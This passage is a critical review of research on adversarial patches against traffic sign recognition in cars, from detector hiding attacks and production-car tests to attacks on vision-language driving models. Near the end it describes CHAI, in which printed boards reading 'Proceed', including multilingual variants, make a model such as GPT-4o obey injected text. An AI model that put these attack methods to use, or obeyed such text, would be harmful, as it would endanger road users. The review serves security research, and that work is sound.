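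The computed patterns clearly beat plain squares only at the two shortest distances. The results also varied with the patch's position, but the paper averages the confidence figures over all three positions, so they don't show which position was most vulnerable.

This study doesn't show that the detector missed the sign. The lowest average confidence in any condition was about 0.40, well above a threshold of 0.25, although single frames may have fallen below that threshold. The scale is also a problem because, at 0.30 metres, the large patch alone filled about 14% of the camera image. A whole stop sign 120 pixels wide, as a car's camera might see it from 15 metres, covers only about 0.6% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame.

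The edge patches in *The Outline of Deception* have much higher success rates, but these are for classifiers that misread cropped pictures. In digital, white-box tests, the best rates were 91.95% for a MobileNet classifier, 89.23% for ResNet18, 84.09% for a classifier called GTSRB-CNN and 80.08% for ResNet50. (The paper's text swaps the MobileNet and ResNet18 figures, but the ranges in its table fit the order given here.)

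Each of these values is the highest reached in 100 rounds of training the patch generator, and the lowest were between 31% and 52%. All four classifiers had read the 265 test pictures correctly beforehand, so the unaltered signs cause no errors. But choosing the best round on the same pictures makes the results look better than they would on new ones.

The researchers also printed some of the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. They chose signs designed to fool GTSRB-CNN that had transferred well to other classifiers in the digital tests. GTSRB-CNN misread 78.3% of the photographs, while the other three classifiers misread 43.3% to 51.7%. The attack succeeded less often as the distance increased. All four classifiers read the unaltered prints correctly, so the ring around the edge caused the errors.

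### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The main figures from these studies describe different events:

| Study | Figure | What it measures | Viewing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, classifiers | 84.8% | Frames with one particular wrong label | Drive from about 76 m, hand-cropped |
| Eykholt and colleagues, detectors | 63.5% | Frames with no stop sign reported | Outdoors, within about 9 m |
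| Hingun and colleagues | 39.2% | Signs missed or misread, out of those found without a patch | Street photographs, rendered patch |
| D'Urso and colleagues | 0.36 | Largest fall in average confidence | Small sign at 0.3 m |
| *The Outline of Deception* | 91.95% | Cropped pictures misread, best of 100 rounds | Digital only |

Even when two studies count the same event, their choice of frames can decide the result. Suppose a car drives from 45 to 15 metres from a sign and the detector misses the sign in 63.5% of frames. If all the misses come first, the detector finds the sign in every frame from about 26 metres on. A tracker that needs four detections in a row then confirms the sign by about 23 metres, early enough to stop from 30 mph. If the misses all come last, the tracker picks up the sign at once but drops it at about 30 metres, after six misses in a row. The patch's success rate is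 the same in both cases, but only the second leaves the car with no tracked sign when it reaches its braking point. Studies that report a per-frame rate should therefore also report the distance of each frame and the longest run of detections.

The confidence threshold matters just as much. If the sign scores 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 in five frames (invented numbers), the attack succeeds in one frame with a threshold of 0.1, in two with 0.25 and in four with 0.8. In the 2018 experiments, YOLO v2 had a threshold of 0.1, while the version of Faster R-CNN had a default of 0.8. Scores from different detectors aren't on the same scale, so nobody can simply convert one result into the other. The poster's nearly equal indoor rates, 85.6% and 85.9%, are therefore not evidence that it transferred without loss.

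The result also depends on how researchers treat signs that the detector misses without any patch. In the July 2017 test at 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 73% of the prints with the many-step pattern and 72% of the unaltered prints, so the pattern raised the miss rate by only about one point. Hingun and colleagues report enough data to calculate the effect of the smallest patch on Faster R-CNN in three ways. The detector missed or misread 50.5% of patched signs, which is 30.3 points more than without a patch, and the patch succeeded on 39.2% of the signs that the detector had found without it. All three figures are correct, but giving only the first would make the patch look much stronger.

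Patch size also has a large effect, but studies report it in different ways. Hingun and colleagues use inches, while D'Urso and colleagues give the share of the whole camera image. The ring in *The Outline of Deception* covers under 10% of a cropped picture on average. It is hard to compare with a 10-inch patch on a 36-inch stop sign, even though the sizes sound similar, because the ring leaves the middle of the sign clear and the inputs and models differ.

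The safest comparisons are within a single experiment. Moving outdoors lowered the 2018 stickers' success against YOLO v2 from 85.0% to 63.5%. In another experiment, realistic rendering lowered the smallest patch's success against Faster R-CNN from 73.1% to 39.2%. The 2018 stickers were larger, the camera was close, and the researchers counted video frames of one sign instead of photographs of many, so the stickers' higher success rate isn't evidence that they were better designed.

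## Do hiding patches work on production cars?

In the first large test on production cars, most hiding attacks failed, but two patterns hid a stop sign from one popular car in every run. Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks on four car models. The attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, or 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% against AI models the attacker didn't know.

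### Four cars on a car park roof

The researchers tested four borrowed or rented cars, which they call C1 to C4. They list the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson, but one of these five is a decoy, included to hide which models they tested. C1 recognises stop signs but not speed limits, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits but not stop signs, and C2 recognises both.

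RP2, SIB and FTE were the only attacks that had already hidden physical signs from models the attacker didn't know. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with advice from the original authors. On the original papers' detectors and distances, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), FTE 98.7% (98.8%) and SIB 84.5% (60.5%). The attacks' failures on the cars are therefore unlikely to be due to poor rebuilding.

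The group computed each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and for a 25 mph speed limit sign. This produced 12 altered signs, which they tested along with an unaltered sign of each kind. They drove each car past each sign three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph, the speed limit there.

An attack counted as successful if the car didn't display the stop sign before passing it, or didn't display the speed limit when it passed the speed limit sign. Nobody tested whether a car would brake.

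| Car and sign | Remembers signs | Runs with the unaltered sign displayed | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The two successful patterns, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Neither attack worked at all when computed on the other's surrogate model.

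The transfer rates in the original papers did not predict which attacks would work on real cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but fooled a real car. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had reported success against an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

Three runs is a small sample, since a pattern that worked half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. But every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which suggests that the outcome is nearly fixed for a given car, pattern and kind of light. Wang and colleagues explain that testing each car already took more than two hours, and that 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

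The test also didn't compare the adversarial stickers with plain ones of the same size. Every car displayed the unaltered signs, so the stickers did cause C2's failures, but plain stickers might also have made it miss a stop sign by covering part of it. Four of the six stop sign patterns didn't fool C2, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The group estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the group counted every car sold by all five brands, including the decoy's, and assumed that one model represents its whole brand. For stop signs, the evidence comes from two cars, one of which was vulnerable.

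Map data probably didn't help the cars, because no map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof. It isn't known why C2's stop sign function was so weak, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that newer detectors take a long time to reach production cars. They reported the results to the manufacturers.

Other results on hiding signs from production cars are narrower. Tsuruoka's group used a speed limit sign, and the red film on the Tesla's camera had no computed pattern.

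### The cars that remember signs

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found a design they call spatial memorization. To test for it, they parked each car, held a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, took it away and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the empty spot. A car that had stored a stop sign would keep the icon on until it passed the spot, and one that had stored a speed limit would display the limit as it passed.

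C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after a minute in every run, while C1 had always lost it after 20 seconds. An ordinary tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds, so C2, C3 and C4 must store the sign in some other way, apparently together with its position. One second was long enough for them to store a sign. The researchers didn't test shorter times, so the minimum might be a single frame.

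This design changes what an attack has to achieve. Suppose a car approaches at speed v, can detect an unaltered sign from distance d, and needs time t to memorise it. In that time it travels v × t metres, so the approach divides into m = d / (v × t) segments. A hiding attack fails if the car memorises the sign in any segment, so it has to succeed in all of them. An appearing attack has to succeed in only one. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates in the segments, the chances of success for the whole approach are:

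hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If every segment has the same rate x, these become xᵐ and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ:

| Success rate per segment | Segments | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 81% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 59% | over 99.9% |

A per-frame average would give 50% for both attacks in the first two rows. At equal rates, hiding is never easier than appearing, because a hiding attack must succeed in every segment, while an appearing attack needs to succeed in only one.

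An uneven success rate is especially bad for a hiding attack. If a patch always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half, its average success rate is 50%, but the car still detects the sign in the near half and memorises it every time.

### What happens to the published success rates

Wang and colleagues applied this measure to white-box attacks. They filmed printed stop signs outdoors from 0 to 30 metres away and tested each attack on the detector it was designed for. Since they didn't know how long a car needs to memorise a sign, they averaged the results over memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

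| Attack and detector | Average success per frame | Success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The paper says it may not be appropriate to call these attacks effective once memory is taken into account. That fits FTE, which hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, but it understates the effect of SIB, which would still hide the sign on almost half of all approaches.

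The RP2 row has a different problem. Most of its 56.8% average success rate comes from the detector's short range, so the fall to 6.6% is weak evidence about the patch. The row's success rates are identical, range by range, to those in the 2023 study of system-level effects by Wang and colleagues. In that study, YOLO v2 couldn't find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and found it in only 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Averaged over the same six ranges, it missed the unaltered sign about 50% of the time and the attacked one 56.8% of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

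The group also tried the three attacks on six detectors they weren't designed for. The average success rate was 39.1% per frame and 12.6% with memory. Wang and colleagues consider this similar to the result on real cars and conclude that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed there.

Success rates differ widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. RP2's reported success rate with memory is 14.5%, but applying the formula to its average rates in each range gives only about 4%. The patch probably worked very well on one or two detectors and hardly at all on the rest, much as it did on the cars.

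### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

The results for individual cars don't fit this explanation well. C1 resisted all six patterns without such memory, and the only car that an attack defeated has it. But the tests covered few cars, and C1 may simply have a better detector, so these results don't refute the explanation.

The scoring may have made C1 look more resistant to attack. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it, and the stated rule sets no minimum display time. If a brief display counted, the attacker had to hide the sign from C1, too, throughout the approach.

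The formula makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the segments are independent. The same sticker, light and detector are present all the way, so an attack that works in one segment is more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, a run would succeed in every segment or fail in all of them. With x = 0.5 and five segments, hiding would then succeed half the time instead of 3.1% of the time. The all-or-nothing results on the cars look more like this extreme case than like independent segments.

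The other assumption is that the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign equals the chance that the car doesn't memorise it during a segment. The accuracy of this approximation depends on how the memory works, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. For example, a one-second segment might have 20 frames, with an independent 90% chance that the detector misses the sign in each. If a single detection were enough for the car to memorise the sign, the attack would succeed only 12% of the time. If the car needed 20 detections in a row, the attack would almost always succeed.

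Speed also affects the attack, because a slow car spends longer in front of the sign and has more chances to memorise it. By the formula, the slow roof test was therefore unusually hard for the attacker. The next table shows calculated rather than measured values, assuming a 30-metre approach and a success rate of 0.9 in every segment.

| Time needed to memorise the sign | Hiding succeeds at 5 mph | Hiding succeeds at 30 mph |
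|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 24% | 79% |
| 0.5 seconds | 6% | 62% |
| 0.1 seconds | under 0.01% | 9% |

In the first row, the slow car passes through about 13 segments and the fast one through just over two. A patch that fails on a roof at 5 mph might therefore hide a sign on most approaches at 30 mph. If the attacks failed because of memory, the 6.67% probably understates the risk at normal speeds, but if the patterns didn't transfer to the cars' detectors, driving faster would make little difference.

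By the same reasoning, the two successes are more worrying than they appear. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. C2 can memorise a sign in a second or less, so its detector must have missed the patched stop sign almost continuously in three runs.

### Hiding a sign until it is too late to brake

If a test judges the attack by the dashboard display, the attack counts as a failure even when the stop sign icon appears only 10 metres before the sign. At 30 mph, that would be too late for a car that brakes by itself to stop at the sign. The 2023 study covered this case.

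Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs, measured how often detectors missed them in each distance range, and had a driving simulator drop detections at random at the same rates. The simulated car used a tracker and a planner from Apollo, and an attack succeeded if the car crossed the stop line. The researchers tested five pairings of attack and detector, which had hidden the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames overall. None made the car cross the line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

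This result depends on how hard the car brakes. A stopping distance of 20 metres at 35 mph implies a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. In a further test at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the car ran the stop sign under the original FTE attack in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. These figures come without matching results for an unaltered sign, so the patch may not have caused all of the violations.

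The researchers then redesigned the attacks as SysAdv, which changes the views of the sign used to compute the patch. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes of the sign equally often. But a car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small, because the number of frames in which it is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s². A width of 40 pixels therefore occurs four times as often as a width of 80, and SysAdv samples sizes in these proportions. It also leaves out distances too short for the car to stop in and distances at which the detector would miss even an unaltered sign.

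The attacker had white-box access. The table shows the share of ten simulated runs in which the car crossed the stop line:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

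The average is about 70%. Changing only the sampling of sizes gave an average of 20%, and limiting only the distances gave 28%, so the method needs both changes. The 10% result also required a penalty for patterns that weren't smooth.

These patches hide signs at a distance but rarely close up. In the last row, the patch hid the sign in more than 93% of frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 4.3% between 10 and 15 metres and in none between 5 and 10 metres. In a car with spatial memorization, a driver watching the dashboard would see the stop sign appear before passing it, which would have counted as a failed attack in the roof test. But a car that relied on the same detector to brake from 35 mph would be too close to stop in time once it detected the sign.

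The memory measure has the same limitation. It covers the whole approach from 30 metres to the sign, but only the part beyond about 15 metres matters for automatic braking at 30 mph. With SIB's published rates and a memory time of one second, the formula gives a success rate of about 70% for the whole approach and over 99% for the part beyond 15 metres. The attack by Zhao's group may therefore be a greater threat to a car that brakes for signs than to one that only displays them, at least if the attacker knows the detector.

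SysAdv has caused violations only in simulation and with white-box access, which few attackers would have to a production car. Wang and colleagues left it out of their later tests on real cars because nobody had shown that it transfers to unknown models. A production-car test of a patch designed for the critical distances would be more demanding than any of the 30 combinations.

### Making a car see a sign that isn't there

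Appearing attacks have worked far better than hiding attacks on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 97% success rate on two commercial systems. Its method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to make posters that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs.

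The researchers tried to make the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning. They placed the poster ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past it ten times in each scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away to clear its memory, so that a success in one run couldn't carry over into the next.

The gap between 97% and 6.67% is in the direction the memory formula predicts, but it doesn't confirm the formula because the cars, signs and methods were all different. In outdoor tests on YOLOv5, the detector used to design the posters, the speed limit poster succeeded in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. In a transfer test on Faster R-CNN, it succeeded in 84% of frames. A pattern that works in nearly every frame would fool a car with or without memory.

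The posters also looked less natural than the idea suggests. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought they saw a real sign of the intended kind. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, though this was about three times the share for two older attacks.

A car that displays a sign on its dashboard doesn't necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where the fake stop sign from their attack, DiffSign, stopped the car in all ten runs. Three earlier versions of the attack never stopped it. The researchers attribute the difference to the car recognising DiffSign's poster from much further away, which gave it more time to react.

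Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, found a similar gap between the model's output and the car's behaviour. They simulated pedestrians wearing T-shirts printed with a red camellia, altered so that a detector would classify it as a stop sign. The simulated car ran Simlingo, a driving agent that describes the scene in text before it acts. They made the patch using a different model, YOLOv5.

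With one standing pedestrian, Simlingo reported a stop sign 18.2 times per run on average, compared with 10.1 times when the T-shirt was plain. The car never stopped for it. For the other tests, the researchers split the picture across two pedestrians, which made it larger, and had them walk beside the car so that it stayed in view. These are the numbers of runs, out of ten, in which the car stopped for a supposed stop sign:

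| What the T-shirts showed | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaltered camellia | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Camellia with the computed pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The movement clearly mattered, because the car stopped only when two pedestrians walked alongside it. The computed pattern's effect is much less certain. With ten runs each, the difference between five stops and three could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.65), and even the difference between five and one is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.14).

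The paper says that the attack transferred to Simlingo, but its controls suggest that most of the effect there came from the flower itself, rather than its altered pattern. A single standing pedestrian with the unaltered flower produced 19.2 stop sign reports per run, slightly more than with the altered one. On YOLOv5, the pattern caused nearly all of the effect, as the altered flower succeeded in 32.57% of tests and the unaltered one in 0.66%.

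In the two simulations, the false sign had to be visible from far enough away or for long enough to stop the car, so a brief success is not always enough for an appearing attack. It may be enough to put an icon on the dashboard of a car that memorises signs.

### Has anyone attacked a sign on a public road?

One news search for malicious use found no report of anyone using a computed patch to hide a traffic sign on a public road. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since the search may have missed cases. A driver who ran a stop sign because of a patch might also blame the car or not notice the stickers.

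The search did find deliberate interference with self-driving cars by much simpler means. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) describes a man in Denver who blocked robotaxis with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, adds that he did this seven times in October alone and that Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000. The man's car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, but nobody has established his motive. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage.

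Waymo's software treats traffic cones as marking an area the car must not enter. The cars recognised the cones correctly and stayed where they were, so the man didn't have to fool their vision models.

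## What changes when the driving model also reasons in language?

The attacks described so far hide a sign by lowering a detector's score for it. A vision-language driving model, which reasons in text before it acts, may have no separate sign detector, so the attacker has to change what the model writes. Researchers have done this in simulation with patches on roadside advertisements, but they targeted pedestrian detection and steering, not traffic signs.

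### From an image to a recommended action

These models usually have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the image. A connecting network converts the features into a form the language model can use. The language model combines them with a written question, such as what the car should do next, and writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. The planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked choose from a fixed list of paths, but a language model can phrase its answer in many ways.

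Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, compared three open-source designs that use only cameras:

- Dolphins works on images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its language model consults the image features as it writes a free description of the scene and a recommendation.
- OmniDrive, in the version they tested, converts the features with a small network and writes text that includes the positions of objects in three dimensions.
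- LeapVAD first picks out critical objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights. A second module then decides what to do, using a fast process for immediate decisions and a slow one for complex reasoning.

LeapVAD comes closest to having a detector, but a vision-language model produces its list of critical objects too.

Dolphins' small input image could make signs hard to recognise even without an attack. A stop sign 45 metres away might be 40 pixels wide in a camera frame 1,920 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the whole frame to fit the encoder, the sign becomes 7 pixels wide. At 15 metres, it would still be only 21 pixels wide after shrinking.

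An attacker who knows the model could try to make the words "stop sign" less likely, but the model might then write "red octagonal sign" or recommend stopping. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on a model's output scores suit detectors, whose output is simple, but have little effect on free text. The paper's attack instead changes the features in the encoder and the connecting network.

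The attack was tested on Dolphins in simulation, with a computed texture covering a whole car. It succeeded on 78% of planning tasks, compared with 14% to 36% for four earlier attacks designed for other vision models. A random texture never succeeded, so the earlier attacks did carry over to Dolphins to some extent. On perception tasks the new attack succeeded only 28% of the time, so the model's plans were easier to disrupt than its descriptions of the scene.

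Some systems combine a language model with a detector. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone tracker called CloudTrack, in which a detector proposes objects and a language model then decides which of them matches a description. A car built this way would still be vulnerable to ordinary hiding attacks, because the language model would never check a sign the detector missed.

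### Missed, omitted or overridden

A vision-language model can fail to act on a stop sign in three ways:

- **Missed:** the model doesn't perceive the sign, and would answer "no" if someone asked whether there was one.
- **Omitted:** the model would report the sign if asked, but leaves it out of its reasoning about what to do.
- **Overridden:** the model mentions the sign but recommends driving on for some other reason.

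Only a missed sign corresponds to a successful hiding attack on a detector. An omitted or overridden sign can have the same result on the road, but it probably requires a different attack and a different defence. (Peng and colleagues designed NutVLM, their defence, for models of this kind.)

If a model's scene description doesn't mention the sign, the model may have missed it or left it out. To find out which, researchers would have to ask about the sign directly, using the same image. Even then, the text may not show what determined the action. In the T-shirt experiment by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the driving agent repeatedly reported a stop sign on a single pedestrian but never stopped for it.

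### Patches on a bus shelter and a billboard

Fernandez and colleagues used two scenes in a driving simulator. In the first, the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h while someone is walking across. The patch fills an advertising panel on a bus shelter and is meant to make the model overlook the pedestrian and recommend accelerating. In the second, the car travels along a highway at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right. A patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

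The attacker could query the models but had no access to their inner workings. Since there was no detector score to lower, the researchers wrote a target answer for each scene and used this loss:

loss = 1 − similarity(model's answer, target answer)

A text encoder turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. For the crossing, the target answer recommended accelerating because the road was clear, so the patch had to change both the action and the reason for it. Each patch took about 6,000 queries, which an attacker could run on a downloaded copy of an open model but could hardly run on somebody's car.

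The researchers took a frame every half second and counted the share in which the model recommended the unsafe action:

| Model | Crossing | Highway | Both scenes | Without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

The patches had a large effect in the simulator. However, the paper reports no test with a random pattern or an ordinary advertisement in the same place, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the computed pattern. It also doesn't establish which design is safest, because the combined rates are within 2.5 percentage points of each other and the margins of error are about the same size. The researchers attribute some of the differences to how each model connects vision to language, but the models also differ in their encoders, language models and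 training.

The longest run of unsafe recommendations in an approach averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scene. Six frames at this rate cover about three seconds, so software that waits for a few frames to agree would not filter out the error. The highway figures are hard to reconcile, more so than those for the crossing. A run of 7.8 frames lasts about 3.4 seconds, and a car at 85 km/h travels 80 metres in that time. That is the whole distance over which the patch is visible, but the paper also states that the attack failed beyond about 30 metres.

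Fernandez and colleagues also searched the models' scene descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "barrier". Combining these results with the rates above gives a minimum for how often a model mentioned the hazard and still recommended the unsafe action. With the patch in place, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and made an unsafe recommendation in 68.4%. These add up to 116.6%, so at least 16.6% of frames must have contained both, assuming that both rates cover the same frames. The last column gives this minimum for each case:

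| Model and scene | Hazard mentioned, no patch | Hazard mentioned, with patch | Mentioned but overridden, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, crossing | 92.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| OmniDrive, crossing | 89.7% | 34.8% | 6.6% |
| LeapVAD, crossing | 94.6% | 48.2% | 16.6% |
| Dolphins, highway | 88.5% | 47.9% | 27.1% |
| OmniDrive, highway | 91.2% | 58.3% | 33.9% |
| LeapVAD, highway | 87.4% | 52.1% | 33.8% |

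At the crossing, Dolphins mostly stopped mentioning the pedestrian. On the highway, all three models often mentioned the barrier and still recommended turning towards it. The word search would count "no pedestrian in sight" as a mention, so even these minimum figures could be somewhat too high. They still suggest that an attacker can sometimes change a model's decision without stopping it from perceiving something.

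None of this measures whether a patch can hide a traffic sign. The patches were also larger than any sticker on a sign could be. The bus shelter patch covered one square metre, about twice the area of a 30-inch stop sign, and the billboard patch covered two square metres.

### Do these patches work on other models?

An attacker at the roadside won't usually know which model a passing car uses. In a second paper, posted in April 2026, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch on each of the three models and tried it on the other two. They used the same two scenes, with five runs per combination. These are the rates of unsafe recommendations at the crossing:

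| Patch computed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the highway, the transferred patches succeeded in 61.7% to 74.3% of frames. A single patch computed on all three models together succeeded 63.5% to 69.8% of the time. The transferred patches did much better than most sign attacks have when transferred between detectors. But the patches only had to work in the scene the researchers had computed them for.

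The abstract gives transfer rates of 73% to 91%. A transfer rate is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model used to compute the patch. The Dolphins patch has a success rate of 58.3% on OmniDrive and 76.0% on Dolphins, so its transfer rate to OmniDrive is 58.3 / 76.0, or 77%.

One transfer rate in the paper doesn't follow this definition. The LeapVAD patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself, so its transfer rate should be 72.1 / 71.7, or 101%. The paper gives 85%, which is 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's 84.4. The highway results contain the same error.

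Fernandez and colleagues rank OmniDrive as the model least affected by patches from other models and suggest that its different vision encoder partly protects it. With the corrected entry, however, OmniDrive's average incoming transfer rate at the crossing rises from 81% to 89%, the highest of the three models. The plain success rates show no protection either, since transferred patches succeeded on average in 63% of frames on Dolphins and 65% on each of the other two.

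The two papers also report different figures for OmniDrive's vulnerability to a patch at the crossing, 71.8% in the first and 84.4% in the second. A gap that large between similar experiments suggests that readers shouldn't put much trust in small differences between these models.

### A patch that adds a sign

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) attacked the perception of traffic signs, but their attack makes a model perceive a sign that isn't there instead of hiding a real one. For their main test, they took 1,000 street scenes and removed those that already contained a stop sign, which left 992.

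They computed each patch using three publicly available vision encoders, adjusting it so that the encoders' features for the street scene moved closer to their features for a picture of the target, such as a stop sign. They also adjusted the patch's shape within a region that a language model had chosen as a plausible location. The patch covered about 1% of the image and was faint, since it could change each colour value by at most 16/255.

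The researchers then tested the patches on general-purpose vision-language models that they had not used to compute the patches. They asked each model to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. GPT-4o reported the false stop sign in 40.3% of scenes, GPT-4.1 in 26.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 14.5%. The best earlier method, FOA-Attack, reached 34.3% on GPT-4o. No model reported the sign in the unaltered scenes. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what the car should do, in 37.4% of scenes it chose an action because of the false sign.

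For a false speed limit sign, the success rate on GPT-4o was 35.0%, compared with 30.0% for FOA-Attack. This test used only 100 images, so the five-image difference could easily be chance.

Printing the patches weakened the attack. Across ten real scenes and four models, the digital patches succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts and the printed ones in 8. Against GPT-4o alone, successes fell from five scenes to two.

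Guo and colleagues left out models built for driving, such as Dolphins, because they considered these models overfitted to particular datasets. Their results therefore show that a small patch can add a sign to a general-purpose model's description, at least for models available in mid-2025. An attacker could adapt the method to hide a sign by using a target picture without one. But the encoder would still process the real sign in the scene, so success at adding a sign is weak evidence of how well hiding one would work.

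### Signs that work through their meaning

Burbano and colleagues put readable commands in front of the camera, such as a board with the word "Proceed". The model reads the words correctly and treats them as an instruction, whereas an adversarial patch in the usual sense makes a model misread what is in front of it. Detectors like those described earlier would ignore such a board because they don't interpret text.

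The attack, called CHAI, needs only the target model's answers. A language model generates short commands, tests them on pictures of the scene and uses the results to generate better ones. A search then chooses among the commands and varies the colours of the letters and the background. In one example, a board reading "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and succeeded in another.

One of the attacked systems was DriveLM, which uses six camera images to answer a series of questions about what is there, what will happen and what the car should do. In this test, an ordinary copy of GPT-4o answered the questions, not a model trained for driving. In scenes where a wrong move could cause a collision, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command in 81.8% of cases. On new images the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without an attack.

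The attack had less effect on InternVL, a smaller open model. It succeeded in 51.3% of cases on new images, but the model already output the command the attacker wanted in 33.1% of cases without any attack. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading of text. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read could also make it more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

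They also printed the boards and tested them with a small robot car that had another robot in its path. With the board on the other robot, GPT-4o generated a command to drive on in 87.8% of cases, compared with 4.3% without it. Its explanation included the risk of a collision but cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a sign that driving forward was safe. The researchers did not test a blank or irrelevant board as a control, but this explanation makes it likely that the words were responsible.

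A board like this leaves the real traffic sign untouched, and human drivers would probably still obey the sign. But people can read the board too, and may report it. Burbano and colleagues therefore tried commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, and showed working examples of each. Ignoring all text would be a poor defense, because a driving model may need to read a sign held up by a road worker.

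### Has anyone hidden a sign from such a model?

A limited search of research papers found no test from 2025 or 2026 in which a patch hid a traffic sign from a vision-language driving model, though one may exist.

The closest result is a single example from Burbano and colleagues. Without an attack, GPT-4o recognised a stop sign and recommended stopping. When they added a command board to the scene, it recommended turning left. They give no success rate for this situation. The command board also worked through its meaning, so the example doesn't show that a computed pattern could do the same.

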